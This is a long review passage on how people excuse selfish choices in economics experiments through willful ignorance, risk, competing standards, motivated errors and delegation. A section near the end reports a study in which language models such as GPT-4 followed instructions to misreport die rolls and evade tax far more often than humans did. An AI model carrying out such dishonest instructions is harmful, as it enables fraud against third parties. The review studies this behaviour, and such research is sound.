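Of the 11 Frankfurt participants who stayed ignorant when both options were free, three said in a questionnaire that they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice". Such answers are not fully reliable, because three other participants looked, found a conflict, took the selfish option and then falsely reported that they had been ignorant.

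*Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the published version of the paper, says the predictions behind these experiments are inconsistent with both outcome-based preferences and concern about what others think. But the false reports suggest that some participants cared what the experimenter thought of them, and the earlier draft allows for this.

*Inconvenient Truths* (2014) varied how much the fair option cost the chooser and how much the recipient could gain. Ignorance became more common when the cost was higher, while the size of the recipient's possible gain had little effect. Simple inattention gives no reason to expect the effect of cost, since a higher cost should, if anything, make people more careful. Indifference could explain it, because fewer people will give up a larger sum for a stranger, so fewer have a use for the facts. So could a desire to avoid an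 expensive obligation.

### When ignorance complies with the norm

The person Spiekermann and Weiss describe is harder to detect because she behaves like an excuse-seeker in all these experiments. When her own money is at stake, she avoids information that could oblige her to give up a dollar. She has no such reason to avoid it when she is dividing money between strangers or has already made her choice. She might even pay a little to stay ignorant. Exley and Kessler's method would classify her as protecting her image, although she may feel that her conduct needs no protection.

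The difference lies in what she thinks she owes the recipient. Grossman and van der Weele asked recipients in one Frankfurt treatment how "social" various choices would be. On average, they rated a dictator who took A in deliberate ignorance as more social than one who took A knowing that it would hurt. Ordinary people thus seem to think that ignorance makes a selfish choice less bad. The rating does not show whether they also think the dictator had no duty to look.

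People's beliefs about norms affect how many of them look. Grossman and Hua cite three sets of experiments, one of them by Spiekermann and Weiss, in which expectations about what others do or approve of could reduce ignorance. This is hard to explain by inattention alone, but it fits both norm-following and excuse-seeking. A reminder that most people look might persuade a norm-follower that she has a duty to find out, or it might equally make ignorance a weaker excuse for someone seeking one.

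### How much of the ignorance is strategic?

The best single estimate is that about a quarter of the ignorance in games where ignorance is the default is strategic, in the sense that people don't look because the answer might stand in the way of a selfish choice. The estimate comes from Exley and Kessler, who have by far the largest samples for a direct test. On average across their six studies, 67% of people stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 16 points more than when it wasn't. Sampling error alone puts that difference anywhere from roughly 12 to 20 points. Exley and Kessler caution against relying on the exact percentages, which varied from 14% to 34% between studies.

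Grossman and van der Weele's timing experiment suggests that about half of those who stay ignorant do so strategically, but its sample was much smaller and the doubt about attention remains. Both lines of evidence fit a range from a seventh to a half. Since 40% of participants in the meta-analysis stayed ignorant, about 10% of all participants would be strategically ignorant, though the share could be as low as 6% or as high as 20%. This estimate does not carry over to games in which people must ask for ignorance. Exley and Kessler found almost no strategic ignorance in such games, but one dictator in eight in Frankfurt paid to stay ignorant. The estimate also includes an unknown number of people who follow the kind of norm that Spiekermann and Weiss describe, so the share who fool their own judgement is presumably smaller.

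## How do risk, ambiguity and competing standards serve as excuses?

People can know exactly what each option will do and still have an excuse if there is more than one respectable reason for choosing. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes an early example from Snyder and colleagues (1979). Participants chose whether to watch a film in an empty room or in one with a person in a wheelchair. They typically chose the empty room when the two rooms were showing different films, but typically did not when both were showing the same film.

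People who were willing to avoid a disabled stranger openly would have chosen the empty room both times. Those who cared only about the film would not have favoured the empty room unless the better film was showing there, which experimenters can rule out by swapping the films. Many participants probably wanted to avoid the stranger but would not do so without an excuse, and the second film let them treat the choice as a matter of taste.

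Ridout shows how odd this behaviour is with a hypothetical participant who likes film 1 better than film 2. If film 1 is showing in both rooms, she joins the stranger. If film 1 is showing in the stranger's room and film 2 in the empty one, she watches film 2 alone. Her preferences form a cycle: she prefers film 1 alone to film 2 alone, film 2 alone to film 1 with the stranger, and film 1 with the stranger to film 1 alone. A fixed ranking of the three options cannot produce this cycle unless it is combined with a need for a presentable reason, an idea on which Ridout builds a formal model. The experiment itself shows only what people typically did in each condition, so it does not establish that any one person would make all these choices.

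### Risk as a reason not to give

Risk is a harder case than films because it is often a good reason to give less. A $20 donation that might never reach anyone does less good, on average, than one that certainly will. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tested whether people also exaggerate such risks when it suits them. She compared how the same people treated the same risk when they could gain from exaggerating it and when they could not.

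Exley recruited 100 Stanford students and first measured how much they cared about the American Red Cross. Each student made 16 choices between $10 for themselves and a donation that rose in steps of $2 from nothing to $30. *X* is the amount at which a student switched to the donation. Students with an *X* of $20 valued $20 for the Red Cross about as much as $10 for themselves. Forty-two students never switched and one switched back and forth, so the main results come from the other 57, whose average *X* was $17.30.

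The students then valued a series of lotteries. Some lotteries offered a chance of $10 for the student, and others a chance of $*X* for the Red Cross. The chance of winning ranged from 5% to 95%, and a losing lottery paid nothing. To measure a lottery's value, Exley asked students to choose between it and each payment in a rising list of certain payments, and noted where they switched. The certain payments went to the student in some lists and to the Red Cross in others.

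The student has a use for an excuse only when the lottery and the certain payment benefit different parties, because only then can she enrich herself at the charity's expense. The table gives the approximate average value of a 50% chance of a payment, as a percentage of the same payment made with certainty.

| The lottery pays | The certain payment goes to | Value of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The student | The student | 50% |
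| The charity | The charity | 50% |
| The student | The charity | 60% |
| The charity | The student | 40% |

Students treated a risk to the charity just as they treated a risk to themselves when they had no conflict of interest. But when there was a conflict, they valued the charity's lottery less and their own more. Both changes led them to keep more money.

The effect was largest for charity lotteries that were almost certain to pay. A student with an *X* of $20 values $20 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself. If her other answers match the averages, she values a 95% chance of that $20, which is worth $19 on average, in two different ways. When the alternative is a certain donation, she values the lottery at $18.40, or 8% less than $20. When the alternative is money for herself, she values it at $6.80, or 32% less than $10, so she would give it up for $8. But if a $20 donation is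 worth $10 to her, an $18.40 donation should be worth about $9.20, and she should turn down the $8.

This calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to the amount of money, but the result does not depend on this assumption. The same student has said that $10 for herself and $20 for the Red Cross are equally good. Under standard expected-utility theory, a 95% chance of the first must then be as good as a 95% chance of the second. Yet she would sell her own lottery for about $9 and the Red Cross lottery for $6.80.

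An ordinary attitude to risk cannot explain this pattern. If the students were unusually cautious with charitable money, they would have been cautious in the second row of the table as well. Plain selfishness cannot explain it either, if the first list measured *X* correctly. A selfish student needs a larger donation before she will give up $10, but her *X* already accounts for that, so adding the same risk to both payments should leave her indifferent between them. Confusion would produce errors in both directions, not just the selfish one. Some students may have suspected that the Red Cross would waste the money or that the experimenter would not hand it over, but Exley points out that such doubts give them no reason to become more tolerant of risks to their own payment.

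She also had the students play the hidden-information game at the end of the session, with the Red Cross as recipient. Twenty of the 100 chose fairly when they knew the payoffs, but stayed ignorant and chose selfishly when they could avoid knowing. In the main sample, such students marked down charity lotteries by about 15 points when their own money was at stake. Students who chose fairly when they knew the payoffs, and looked at them when they could have stayed ignorant, marked the lotteries down by about six. This suggests that some people are generally inclined to use excuses, though only about 14 students in the main sample avoided the information and chose selfishly in this way.

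In a second experiment, 44 students divided money between themselves and another participant instead of a charity. The results were similar and, if anything, stronger. When their interests conflicted with their partner's, the 29 students whose answers Exley could use valued their own lotteries about 10 points higher and their partner's about 12 points lower.

### How much depends on the first list

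This method's weak point is that every comparison relies on *X*, which comes from a single list. Suppose a student's answers give an *X* of $20, but her true *X* is $30. A guaranteed $20 for the Red Cross is then worth about $6.67 of her own money to her, and a 95% chance of it about $6.33. She would sell that lottery for well under $10, as an excuse-seeker would, even though the risk barely affected her.

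Exley guards against small errors by rounding *X* up, which biases her results against showing excuses, but larger errors may not cancel out because she excludes students who never switched. Someone whose true *X* is above $30 enters the main sample only by answering too low. An *X* that is too low would also produce the largest gap where the lottery is nearly certain to pay, as in Exley's results. The link with the hidden-information game makes such errors less likely to be the whole explanation, but careless people might both misstate their *X* and overlook the button.

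Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, repeated part of the experiment in France, using only 50% lotteries and letting participants choose one of three well-known charities. They recruited 200 people and analysed 178. In the whole group, a conflict of interest raised the value people placed on their own lotteries by 28 points and lowered the value they placed on the charity's lotteries by nine.

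These figures include 71 people who would not give up €10 even for a €30 donation. The researchers recorded their *X* as €30, which is too low. If one of them had a true *X* of €60 and was indifferent to risk, she would value a certain €30 donation at €5 and a 50% chance of it at €2.50. The researchers would therefore record a value of 25% instead of the expected 50%. She would also want a certain €30 donation before giving up a 50% chance of €10 for herself, so they would record 100%, where they again expected 50%. She would seem to be using risk as an excuse when she just cares little about the charity.

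Without those 71 people, the data clearly support only half of Exley's result. Participants still valued their own lotteries 17 points higher when the alternative was a donation, but they valued the charity's lotteries only 2.6 points lower when the alternative was money for themselves, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about three, whereas Exley found a fall of about 10 points at the same odds.

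Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants, who had fewer lists to complete, may have remembered earlier answers and stuck to them. They also call the smaller sample a very conservative test because it leaves out the selfish people who are most prone to making excuses. That may be true, but researchers cannot use this method to distinguish those people's excuses from their indifference, so the smaller sample provides better evidence.

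The better-supported finding is therefore that people overrate a gamble they could keep for themselves when the alternative is a guaranteed donation. The everyday equivalent is a donation whose cost to the donor is uncertain. Garcia and colleagues mention living kidney donors, who may have to pay for travel and lose wages. In one study of 100 donors, more than half had costs under $1,000, but a third had costs over $5,000. Someone who would rather not donate can dwell on the larger figure. There is weaker evidence that people exaggerate the risk of a charity wasting their money, although charities probably hear that excuse more often.

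### Unknown odds

In these lotteries, participants knew the odds. Economists call this *risk* and use *ambiguity* for cases in which people do not know the odds or know them only roughly. Ambiguity should make a better excuse because it lets people form their own estimate.

In a 2010 experiment by Haisley and Weber, as Ridout describes it, participants chose between a fairly equal division of money and an unequal one that gave them a large prize and a stranger a lottery between two small prizes. They tended to choose the equal division when the lottery's odds were known and the unequal one when the odds were unknown, even though the small prizes were just as small in both cases.

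People who were simply selfish would have taken the large prize in both cases. A liking for ambiguity does not explain the difference either, because participants preferred the risky lottery when Haisley and Weber asked them to choose between a risky and an ambiguous one. Participants who made that choice just before dividing the money tended not to become more selfish under ambiguity. They had just shown that they disliked unknown odds, so they could hardly assume that the stranger would welcome such odds. If confusion about the lottery had caused the selfishness, making this choice first would not have removed it.

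Garcia and colleagues object that people might give less under ambiguity because they think an ambiguous donation does less good. The objection is reasonable when the donation is the ambiguous option, as in their own experiment. It does not apply to Haisley and Weber's design as Ridout describes it, because the selfish option was the ambiguous one. A person who disliked ambiguity on the stranger's behalf would have chosen the selfish option less often.

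Haisley and Weber also asked participants to estimate what the recipient's lottery was worth, and the estimates were less accurate under ambiguity than under risk. Garcia and colleagues reply that participants were judging a decision they had already made, so the error could have arisen afterwards through flattering memories. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it doesn't explain the choices.

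In their own experiment, Garcia and colleagues included lotteries for which participants knew only that the chance of winning lay between 25% and 75%, or between 0% and 100%. Participants disliked these lotteries more than those with a known 50% chance, whether they or the charity stood to benefit. But a conflict of interest changed their valuations by about the same amount under ambiguity as under risk. It raised the value they placed on their own lotteries by 30 points under ambiguity and 28 under risk, and lowered the value they placed on the charity's by seven points under ambiguity and nine under risk. Neither difference between ambiguity and risk is statistically significant, and widening the range of possible odds made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether participants had already valued a lottery for themselves, which might have removed the excuse as it did in Haisley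 and Weber's study.

Cettolin, Riedl and Tran also found that people gave about as much under ambiguity as under risk. On this evidence, ambiguity can serve as an excuse, but there is little reason to think it is generally a better one than risk. Haisley and Weber's result may depend on a particular feature of their design.

### Choosing the standard that pays

People can also agree on every fact and disagree about which standard applies. Ridout cites a study by Norton and colleagues in which participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and in the other these advantages were reversed. Participants favoured the man in both versions, denied that sex had influenced them, and cited whichever qualification he had more of. Either standard is defensible, and a participant who cited education might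 have meant it. Only comparing the two versions reveals the bias, because no consistent view of education and experience favours the man both times.

Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido found something similar with money, again in Ridout's account. Participants took a multiple-choice test and earned a random wage for each correct answer. One member of each pair then divided the pair's joint earnings. Suppose Ann gets 12 answers right at 50 cents each, earning $6, and Ben gets eight right at $1.50 each, earning $12. Ann receives $9 if the $18 is split equally, $6 if it is split in proportion to earnings, and $10.80 if it is split in proportion to correct answers.

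If Ann is in charge, she gets the most by insisting that only correct answers should count, while Ben would get the most by insisting on earnings. The participants' choices tended to follow this pattern, and those with both low wages and few correct answers favoured an equal split. A purely selfish person would have kept the whole $18. These participants took only what some recognised standard allowed, but which standard they favoured depended on how much it paid them. Advisers who earn more from one recommendation may similarly be able to favour whichever view of a good investment supports it.

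The results so far do not show whether people come to believe in the standard they use. Konow's letter-stuffing experiment offers more evidence on this. Dictators received arbitrarily higher credit for the same work and, according to Spiekermann, kept 59% of the joint earnings on average in the first decision, although equal work suggested 50%. When they later divided money between two strangers with the same unequal credits, 39% of those analysed gave more to the stranger with the higher credit.

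The likeliest explanation for the second decision is that some dictators had adopted the convenient standard and kept applying it when it no longer benefited them. Selfishness cannot explain the decision directly, because the dictators gained nothing from it. The task does not seem to have been confusing either, since the control group, who made only the disinterested decision, divided the money equally. However, the dictators may instead have identified with the better-credited stranger or wanted to appear consistent.

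The 39% is a share of only the dictators whose choices fit the theory. Konow left out those who had kept less than half in the first decision, and those who had kept less for themselves than they later gave to the better-credited stranger. Most of the remaining dictators still showed no bias in the second decision. They may have used the credits as a pretext without changing their view of what was fair, or they may never have needed a pretext.

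In Bicchieri and Chavez's ultimatum game, 81% of proposers but only 51% of receivers thought it fair to let a coin flip decide whether the proposer got half of the $10 or $8 of it. Most people in both roles agreed that an equal split was fair and that simply keeping $8 was not. So proposers understood the idea of fairness and did not apply it to every option that paid them more. They disagreed with receivers about the coin flip, the one option whose fairness was debatable.

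Proposers also thought their view was widely shared. On average, they guessed that 76% of receivers would call the coin toss fair, 25 points above the true figure. Receivers guessed 46%, which was close. In both groups, the average guess was five points below the group's own rate of approval, so people may have assumed that others thought as they did. If so, proposers overestimated receivers' approval because most of them considered the coin toss fair themselves.

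The gap does not show which side was biased, because both had an interest in the answer. Proposers may have judged the coin toss too leniently, but receivers may also have judged it too strictly, since it favoured proposers on average. A neutral group like Konow's would help settle this. Proposers may also have called the coin toss fair without quite believing it, although their mistaken guesses about the receivers suggest they were not only defending themselves in public.

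### Mistakes that pay

People can reasonably differ in how they weigh a coin toss or a 5% risk, but a sum has only one correct answer. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) asked whether people also make mistakes because the mistakes give them an excuse. For example, someone deciding whether to donate might have to add up several amounts to see how much the charity would receive. If she underestimates the total, she can keep her money and blame an honest mistake.

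Exley and Kessler ran three sets of experiments for *Motivated Errors*, one of them in an environment so simple that there was little room for error. The working-paper version reports 5,432 participants. People made addition errors when the errors could help justify a selfish choice, but not when the researchers removed the selfish motive. This is good evidence against plain confusion, because people who could not do the sum would have got it wrong in both cases.

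Carelessness is harder to rule out. A person who intends to keep the money anyway may not bother to add up what the charity would get. She will then seem to have made a mistake, though she didn't need one as an excuse. The other experiments bear on this. In some, participants were prone to correlation neglect, treating two pieces of information as independent when they partly repeat each other. In others, they were prone to anchoring, letting an initial number pull their estimates toward it.

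Selfish motives made these errors larger in some cases and smaller in others. Carelessness cannot fully explain this, because people who had merely stopped paying attention should not have become more accurate. But they could have become more accurate without reasoning any better, if a general tendency to keep the money offset an error that favoured the other side. The result for addition is therefore the clearer evidence that people get things wrong because it suits them.

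Grossman and Hua single out the study as careful work. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced all the reported results exactly from the original data and code. However, they found that the code was poorly annotated and essential participant-level data were missing, so they could not thoroughly check whether the results depend on particular analysis choices. Because they used the existing data, they did not test whether new participants would make the same mistakes.

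## Why do people act more selfishly through others?

People can also excuse a selfish choice by bringing someone else into the decision, so that the result is not entirely their own doing. Dana and colleagues tested two versions of this in their 2007 paper, alongside the hidden-information game. In one treatment, two dictators decided together. In the other, a computer chose for dictators who took too long.

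### Two dictators, one recipient

Each pair of dictators shared a recipient, and both chose between A and B at the same time. If both chose A, they got $6 each and the recipient got $1. If either chose B, all three got $5. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that 65% of these dictators chose A, compared with 26% of those who decided alone.

Either dictator could guarantee the fair result by choosing B. Each dictator's choice mattered only if her partner chose A, in which case she faced the same choice as in the baseline. Having a partner made choosing A less likely to hurt the recipient, but it reduced the dictator's chance of gaining the dollar to the same degree.

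Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room*, a blog post on the paper, takes the result to mean that people reveal their true preferences only when nobody can single them out for condemnation. But adding a second dictator also changes the payoffs, since choosing A now benefits another person. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who decides alone chooses B if β, her dislike of being ahead, is above 0.2. With three players, the model averages her lead over the other two. She is $5 ahead of the recipient and level with her partner, so the selfish outcome is worth 6 − 2.5β to her, and she chooses B only if β is above 0.4. Someone with a β of 0.3 would therefore switch from B to A without needing an excuse. This makes the treatment weaker evidence of moral wiggle room than the hidden-information game, where preferences over payoffs cannot explain the results.

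The size of the effect is also uncertain, because only 20 dictators took part in the original treatment. Kirchkamp and Strobel repeated it with about 60 dictators in each condition, and the rise in selfish choices was not statistically significant. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, counted 24 selfish choices out of 40 with a partner and 11 out of 30 without one, though some people chose twice. People are probably more selfish when they share a decision, but by less than the 2007 figures suggest.

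### Letting the clock decide

In the timer treatment, the computer picked A or B at random if the dictator did not choose quickly enough. The recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Regner reports that 24% of dictators let the time run out, although they seem to have had long enough to choose, and that selfish choices also became more common.

Waiting makes no sense for a dictator who cares only about payoffs, because she can choose the option she prefers, whereas waiting gives her an even chance of getting the other one. It also doesn't help a dictator who worries only about the recipient's opinion, because the recipient can't tell whether she or the computer chose, even if she picks A at once. Waiting does help someone who would like the extra dollar but would rather not be the person who took it. However, a dictator who was just slow to decide would look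 the same as one who waited on purpose.

Regner added the same kind of timer to a trust game. The first player could take a safe payoff of 2 each, or let the second player choose either 5 each or 6 for herself and 1 for the first player. The timer ran for about four seconds. Over two rounds, 10 of 48 second players (21%) let it run out, although they knew about the limit and had confirmed they were ready.

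Van der Weele and colleagues had used a similar timer in a trust game, and only two of their 256 second players ran out of time. Slowness should have affected both experiments, so it probably does not explain Regner's result. Regner points out that 62.5% of van der Weele's second players were selfish even without the timer, which left fewer people in need of an excuse. That could explain why the timer did not make selfish choices more common there, but it explains the lack of waiting less convincingly. Roughly 100 of the 256 would still have been fair, and if a fifth of them had waited, about 20 would have run out of time. Waiting may be a real way of avoiding responsibility, but researchers cannot yet produce it reliably.

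### Hiring someone to decide

Unlike a computer that picks at random, a human agent may try to please the dictator. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants, called principals, repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. A substantial share of the divisions were fair when principals decided for themselves. Many principals delegated when they could, and recipients then got significantly less, in many cases close to nothing.

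When principals hire agents repeatedly, they can get a selfish result without asking for it. Suppose one agent gives recipients $3 of every $10 and another gives them nothing. A principal who notices that she earned $7 with the first can hire the second in the next round. Agents who want work then have a reason to give less, and the generous ones lose clients. The principal only chooses an agent, who only does what clients seem to want. Hamman and colleagues suggest that the two share the responsibility, so each bears less of it.

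Recipients may get less because agents think serving the principal is their job, so the fall in what they get does not prove that principals were looking for an excuse. An experiment by Szymczak (2026) supports this possibility. Agents received a flat wage under an unenforceable contract, and they chose how hard to work and how much to transfer to or from a third party. Principals set targets that respected ethical limits, but agents still took money from the third party on average, and those with prosocial traits gave no more than the others. A principal in this arrangement can give respectable instructions and still benefit from an agent's excessive loyalty.

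However, delegation does not always hurt recipients. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate and found that those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. The most selfish principals may have preferred to secure the money themselves. If so, delegation should appeal most to people who want the money but are somewhat reluctant to take it.

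### Who gets the blame

Delegation may also protect people from others' anger. Potters quotes Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave "affairs of reproach" to others and keep "affairs of grace" in their own hands. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested the first part. Participants could choose a fair division, an unfair one or delegate the choice, and others could then punish them. Delegating reduced the punishment, and the researchers concluded that avoiding blame can be a strong motive to delegate. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) found that people are both punished and rewarded less when they act through an intermediary. The finding about reward fits the second part of Machiavelli's advice, since a prince who delegates a favour may get less credit for it.

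Delegating can shift blame to an intermediary who had no fair option. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013), a dictator who delegated left the intermediary to choose between two unfair divisions, so only the dictator could have prevented an unfair result. Participants still punished a delegating dictator less than one who chose an unfair division directly, and she earned more as a result. They also punished the intermediary more than when the dictator chose, even though the intermediary could not be blamed for passing up a fair division.

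Participants did not give the intermediary this extra punishment when she could only start a random draw between the two unfair divisions. They therefore seem to blame whoever makes the last real choice, even if no available choice is fair. This is a mistake if blame should depend on who could have prevented the harm, and a selfish person can exploit it.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In the *Shifting Blame?* (2018) experiment, participants punished more when a spokesperson announced the decision than when the decision maker did. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision makers were more likely to explain why the decision was necessary. Recipients seem to have interpreted the regret as an attempt to shift blame.

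### Blame from others and blame from oneself

People may delegate to avoid punishment or to feel that they did nothing wrong. The punishment experiments show that delegating does reduce punishment, but not that this is the main reason people delegate. Oexl and Grossman also compared the punishment dictators expected for an unfair division they chose themselves with the punishment they expected for one they delegated. The difference had little connection with whether they delegated. Some dictators may have delegated to ease their conscience, but the expectations may also have been too imprecise to reveal a link.

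An experiment can isolate self-blame only if delegating changes nothing for onlookers. The timer treatment comes closest of the designs described here, because the recipient cannot tell who chose, but its results conflict.

Regner describes a trust game by Regner and Matthey in which second players stated how much they would return to the first player under four scenarios. In one scenario the money would certainly arrive, while in the other three the transfer might fail, and the second player would then keep the money. The second players then learned that they could pick which scenario would apply. Of those who returned money in the certain scenario, 40% took advantage of the uncertainty.

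This design identifies people who return money when nothing can interfere, so it meets the restraint test. Those who then used the uncertainty chose to let chance undo their generosity, although they could have kept more by stating a smaller amount in the certain scenario. Inattention is unlikely to explain this choice, but the choice does not show whom they wanted to satisfy, because a failed transfer may also make a better impression on the other player than a small one.

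A simpler method is to ask people how they feel. Kirchkamp and Strobel had dictators rate their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100 after choosing but before learning the result. Dictators with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone. But they expected to feel only five points less guilty if the selfish result occurred, and the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points lower to six points higher. People who share a decision evidently notice that they have less responsibility, but these results are not good evidence that they feel better about a selfish act, which the rating test requires.

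*Estimating peoples' dilution of responsibility through delegation*, a trial planned for August 2024 to December 2025, would measure the effect in money. Dictators would state how much they would pay to make a selfish division more likely, both when they decide themselves and when a randomly chosen agent decides. Someone who would pay 50 cents when deciding themselves and 80 cents when an agent decides values the reduced responsibility at 30 cents. That sum would cover both kinds of blame unless the recipient doesn't know who decided.

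### Delegating to AI systems

People can now delegate to AI systems as well as to each other. In 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies of this in the journal *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants. Many used a die-roll task, in which participants see a roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed an AI system to report them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the following figures.

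| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A rule-based system | Specified what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A system trained on examples | Chose data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| A system with a general goal | Chose a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

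The researchers' explanation is that people cheat more when they don't have to spell it out. A participant who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has plainly asked for a lie, while one who moves a slider toward profit has only expressed a priority and can let the machine determine what that involves.

The different instruction methods may exaggerate this pattern. If only the accuracy end of the seven-point scale counted as honest, a participant who picked a point at random would be honest one time in seven (14%), which is about the rate observed. Someone who picked at random from the three sets of training data would be honest a third of the time. But random choice cannot explain all the dishonesty, because between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in the goal-setting version cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28% of everyone in that version, twice the share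 that random choice would produce.

In later studies, participants wrote free-form instructions for a language model and for a human agent in the die-roll task and in a game where people could evade tax by misreporting income. There was some evidence that participants intended more dishonesty when instructing the AI system, but the agents differed more clearly in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Humans and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty in the die-roll task, 42% of humans complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, the rates were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4.

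Many of the humans refused, even though they could have earned a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. People who delegate to a machine lose that check on their conduct. But this part of the research is less relevant to moral wiggle room, because someone who openly asks an agent to cheat has little ambiguity to use as an excuse.

The pattern also held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to their successors. The researchers also tested safeguards ranging from general encouragement of ethical behavior to explicit bans on cheating. An explicit ban in the user's instructions worked best, but a person who wants the model to cheat is unlikely to add one.

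Two experiments that predate ChatGPT provide no evidence that people found machines especially attractive as scapegoats. In one of Kirchkamp and Strobel's treatments, a computer replaced the second dictator and chose A as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions. Participants' choices did not differ significantly from those made with a human partner, and they felt about as responsible for the outcome. Kirchkamp and Strobel also describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, in which people could delegate a decision to a person or to an algorithm that copied human behaviour. Only 27% chose the algorithm, and impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human.

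In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. Prosocial participants were more likely to use it than selfish ones, so the lower transfers probably did not occur because its users were more selfish to begin with. People who thought the AI system bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it.

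Curiosity about ChatGPT could have attracted some of these participants, but it would not explain why they gave less. Tontrup and Sprigman included a control condition that replaced the chatbot with an ordinary computer program, to separate the effect of the AI system's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any software. Using the chatbot took extra time, which participants could have avoided by making the transfer themselves. Choosing it anyway is therefore closer to seeking an excuse than failing to click a button is.

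## Do excuses change what people privately believe, or only what others see?

A dictator who has a chatbot make a stingy transfer for her may want the recipient to think better of her, or she may want to think better of herself. The excuse can fool her own judgement only in the second case. If she knows exactly what she did, it can at most fool other people.

Willful ignorance was about as common in Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment as in the original, so fear of the experimenter's opinion probably does not explain most of it. A dictator could still care what the recipient thinks, even if the two never meet.

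### Paying to keep the recipient in the dark

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested how much the recipient's knowledge matters. They asked 40 student dictators at Carnegie Mellon University to each divide $10 with someone else in the room, who would then receive a full explanation of the game. After the dictators had written down their division, but before the recipients had heard anything, the researchers unexpectedly offered each dictator the option to take $9 and leave. If the dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide.

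Eleven of the 40 dictators (28%) accepted. A dictator who cares only about money should refuse, because she could keep all $10. One who cares even slightly about the recipient should also refuse, because she could keep $9 and give the recipient $1.

Dictators might have taken the exit for reasons unrelated to the recipient's opinion. They may have felt less responsible after leaving, liked having the choice taken away, or read the offer of an exit as a hint from the experimenter. In a second study, the researchers therefore added a private version of the game, in which the recipient would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. If any of these three reasons explained the exits, dictators should have left this game too. But only one of 24 did, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original game.

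Quiet exit is good evidence that people care what the recipient knows. Exiting hides the choice only from him, because the dictator and the experimenter both know she took $9 and left him nothing. If she mainly wanted to think of herself as generous, she would have little reason to pay a dollar to cancel her own gift.

She may, however, believe that keeping the money is wrong only if it disappoints someone who knows what he could have had. By that standard, leaving quietly is better than keeping the money openly, and she has not deceived herself. Spiekermann and Weiss raise the same difficulty about ignorance.

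Dana and colleagues suggest a simple formula for a dictator who cares about the recipient's expectations. Suppose she thinks he expects $5. If she gives *m* dollars, up to that amount, her utility is

10 − *m* − *a*(5 − *m*),

where *a* measures how much it bothers her to fall short. Each dollar she gives costs her 1 and saves her *a*. If *a* is above 1, she gives $5 and has a utility of 5. If *a* is below 1, she gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5*a*. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing. She will therefore leave whenever *a* is above 0.2. With an *a* of 0.5, for example, she would keep all $10 if she had to play, for a utility of 7.5, but would rather pay a dollar to escape.

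The formula explains why three of the 18 dictators who had planned to give nothing still paid to leave. But it predicts that everyone who gives because of the recipient's expectations will leave, and only 17 of the 43 givers in the two standard games did. The other 26 presumably had another reason for giving, such as concern for the recipient or a personal standard, though some may have stayed only because they disliked going back on a decision.

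In the private game, 13 of 24 dictators gave something even though the recipient would never know that anyone had made a choice. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the repeat of the standard game, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. An audience may therefore explain only part of the dictators' generosity.

The same concern appears in trust games. Li and Cox's *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* compared how people treated a player who had trusted them with money when that player would learn of a betrayal and when he would not. The payoffs were identical, but more people betrayed the player when he would not find out.

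### What observers think of people who look

An excuse protects a person's reputation only if other people accept it. In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) asked what observers infer from someone's decision to look at the payoffs. In their online experiment with 1,088 people, decision makers chose between 20 cents each for themselves and another person, or 30 cents for themselves and 10 for the other person. Some knew only which option was fair and which favoured themselves, and could choose whether to see the amounts. Observers guessed what various decision makers had done and earned 20 cents for a correct guess.

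Observers expected people who chose to look at the amounts to choose selfishly about 12 percentage points more often than people who were shown the amounts without asking. Those who chose to look were actually slightly less selfish, though that difference could be due to chance. Observers overestimated how often this group chose selfishly by 23 points. This was probably a sincere mistake, because observers could earn money by guessing accurately.

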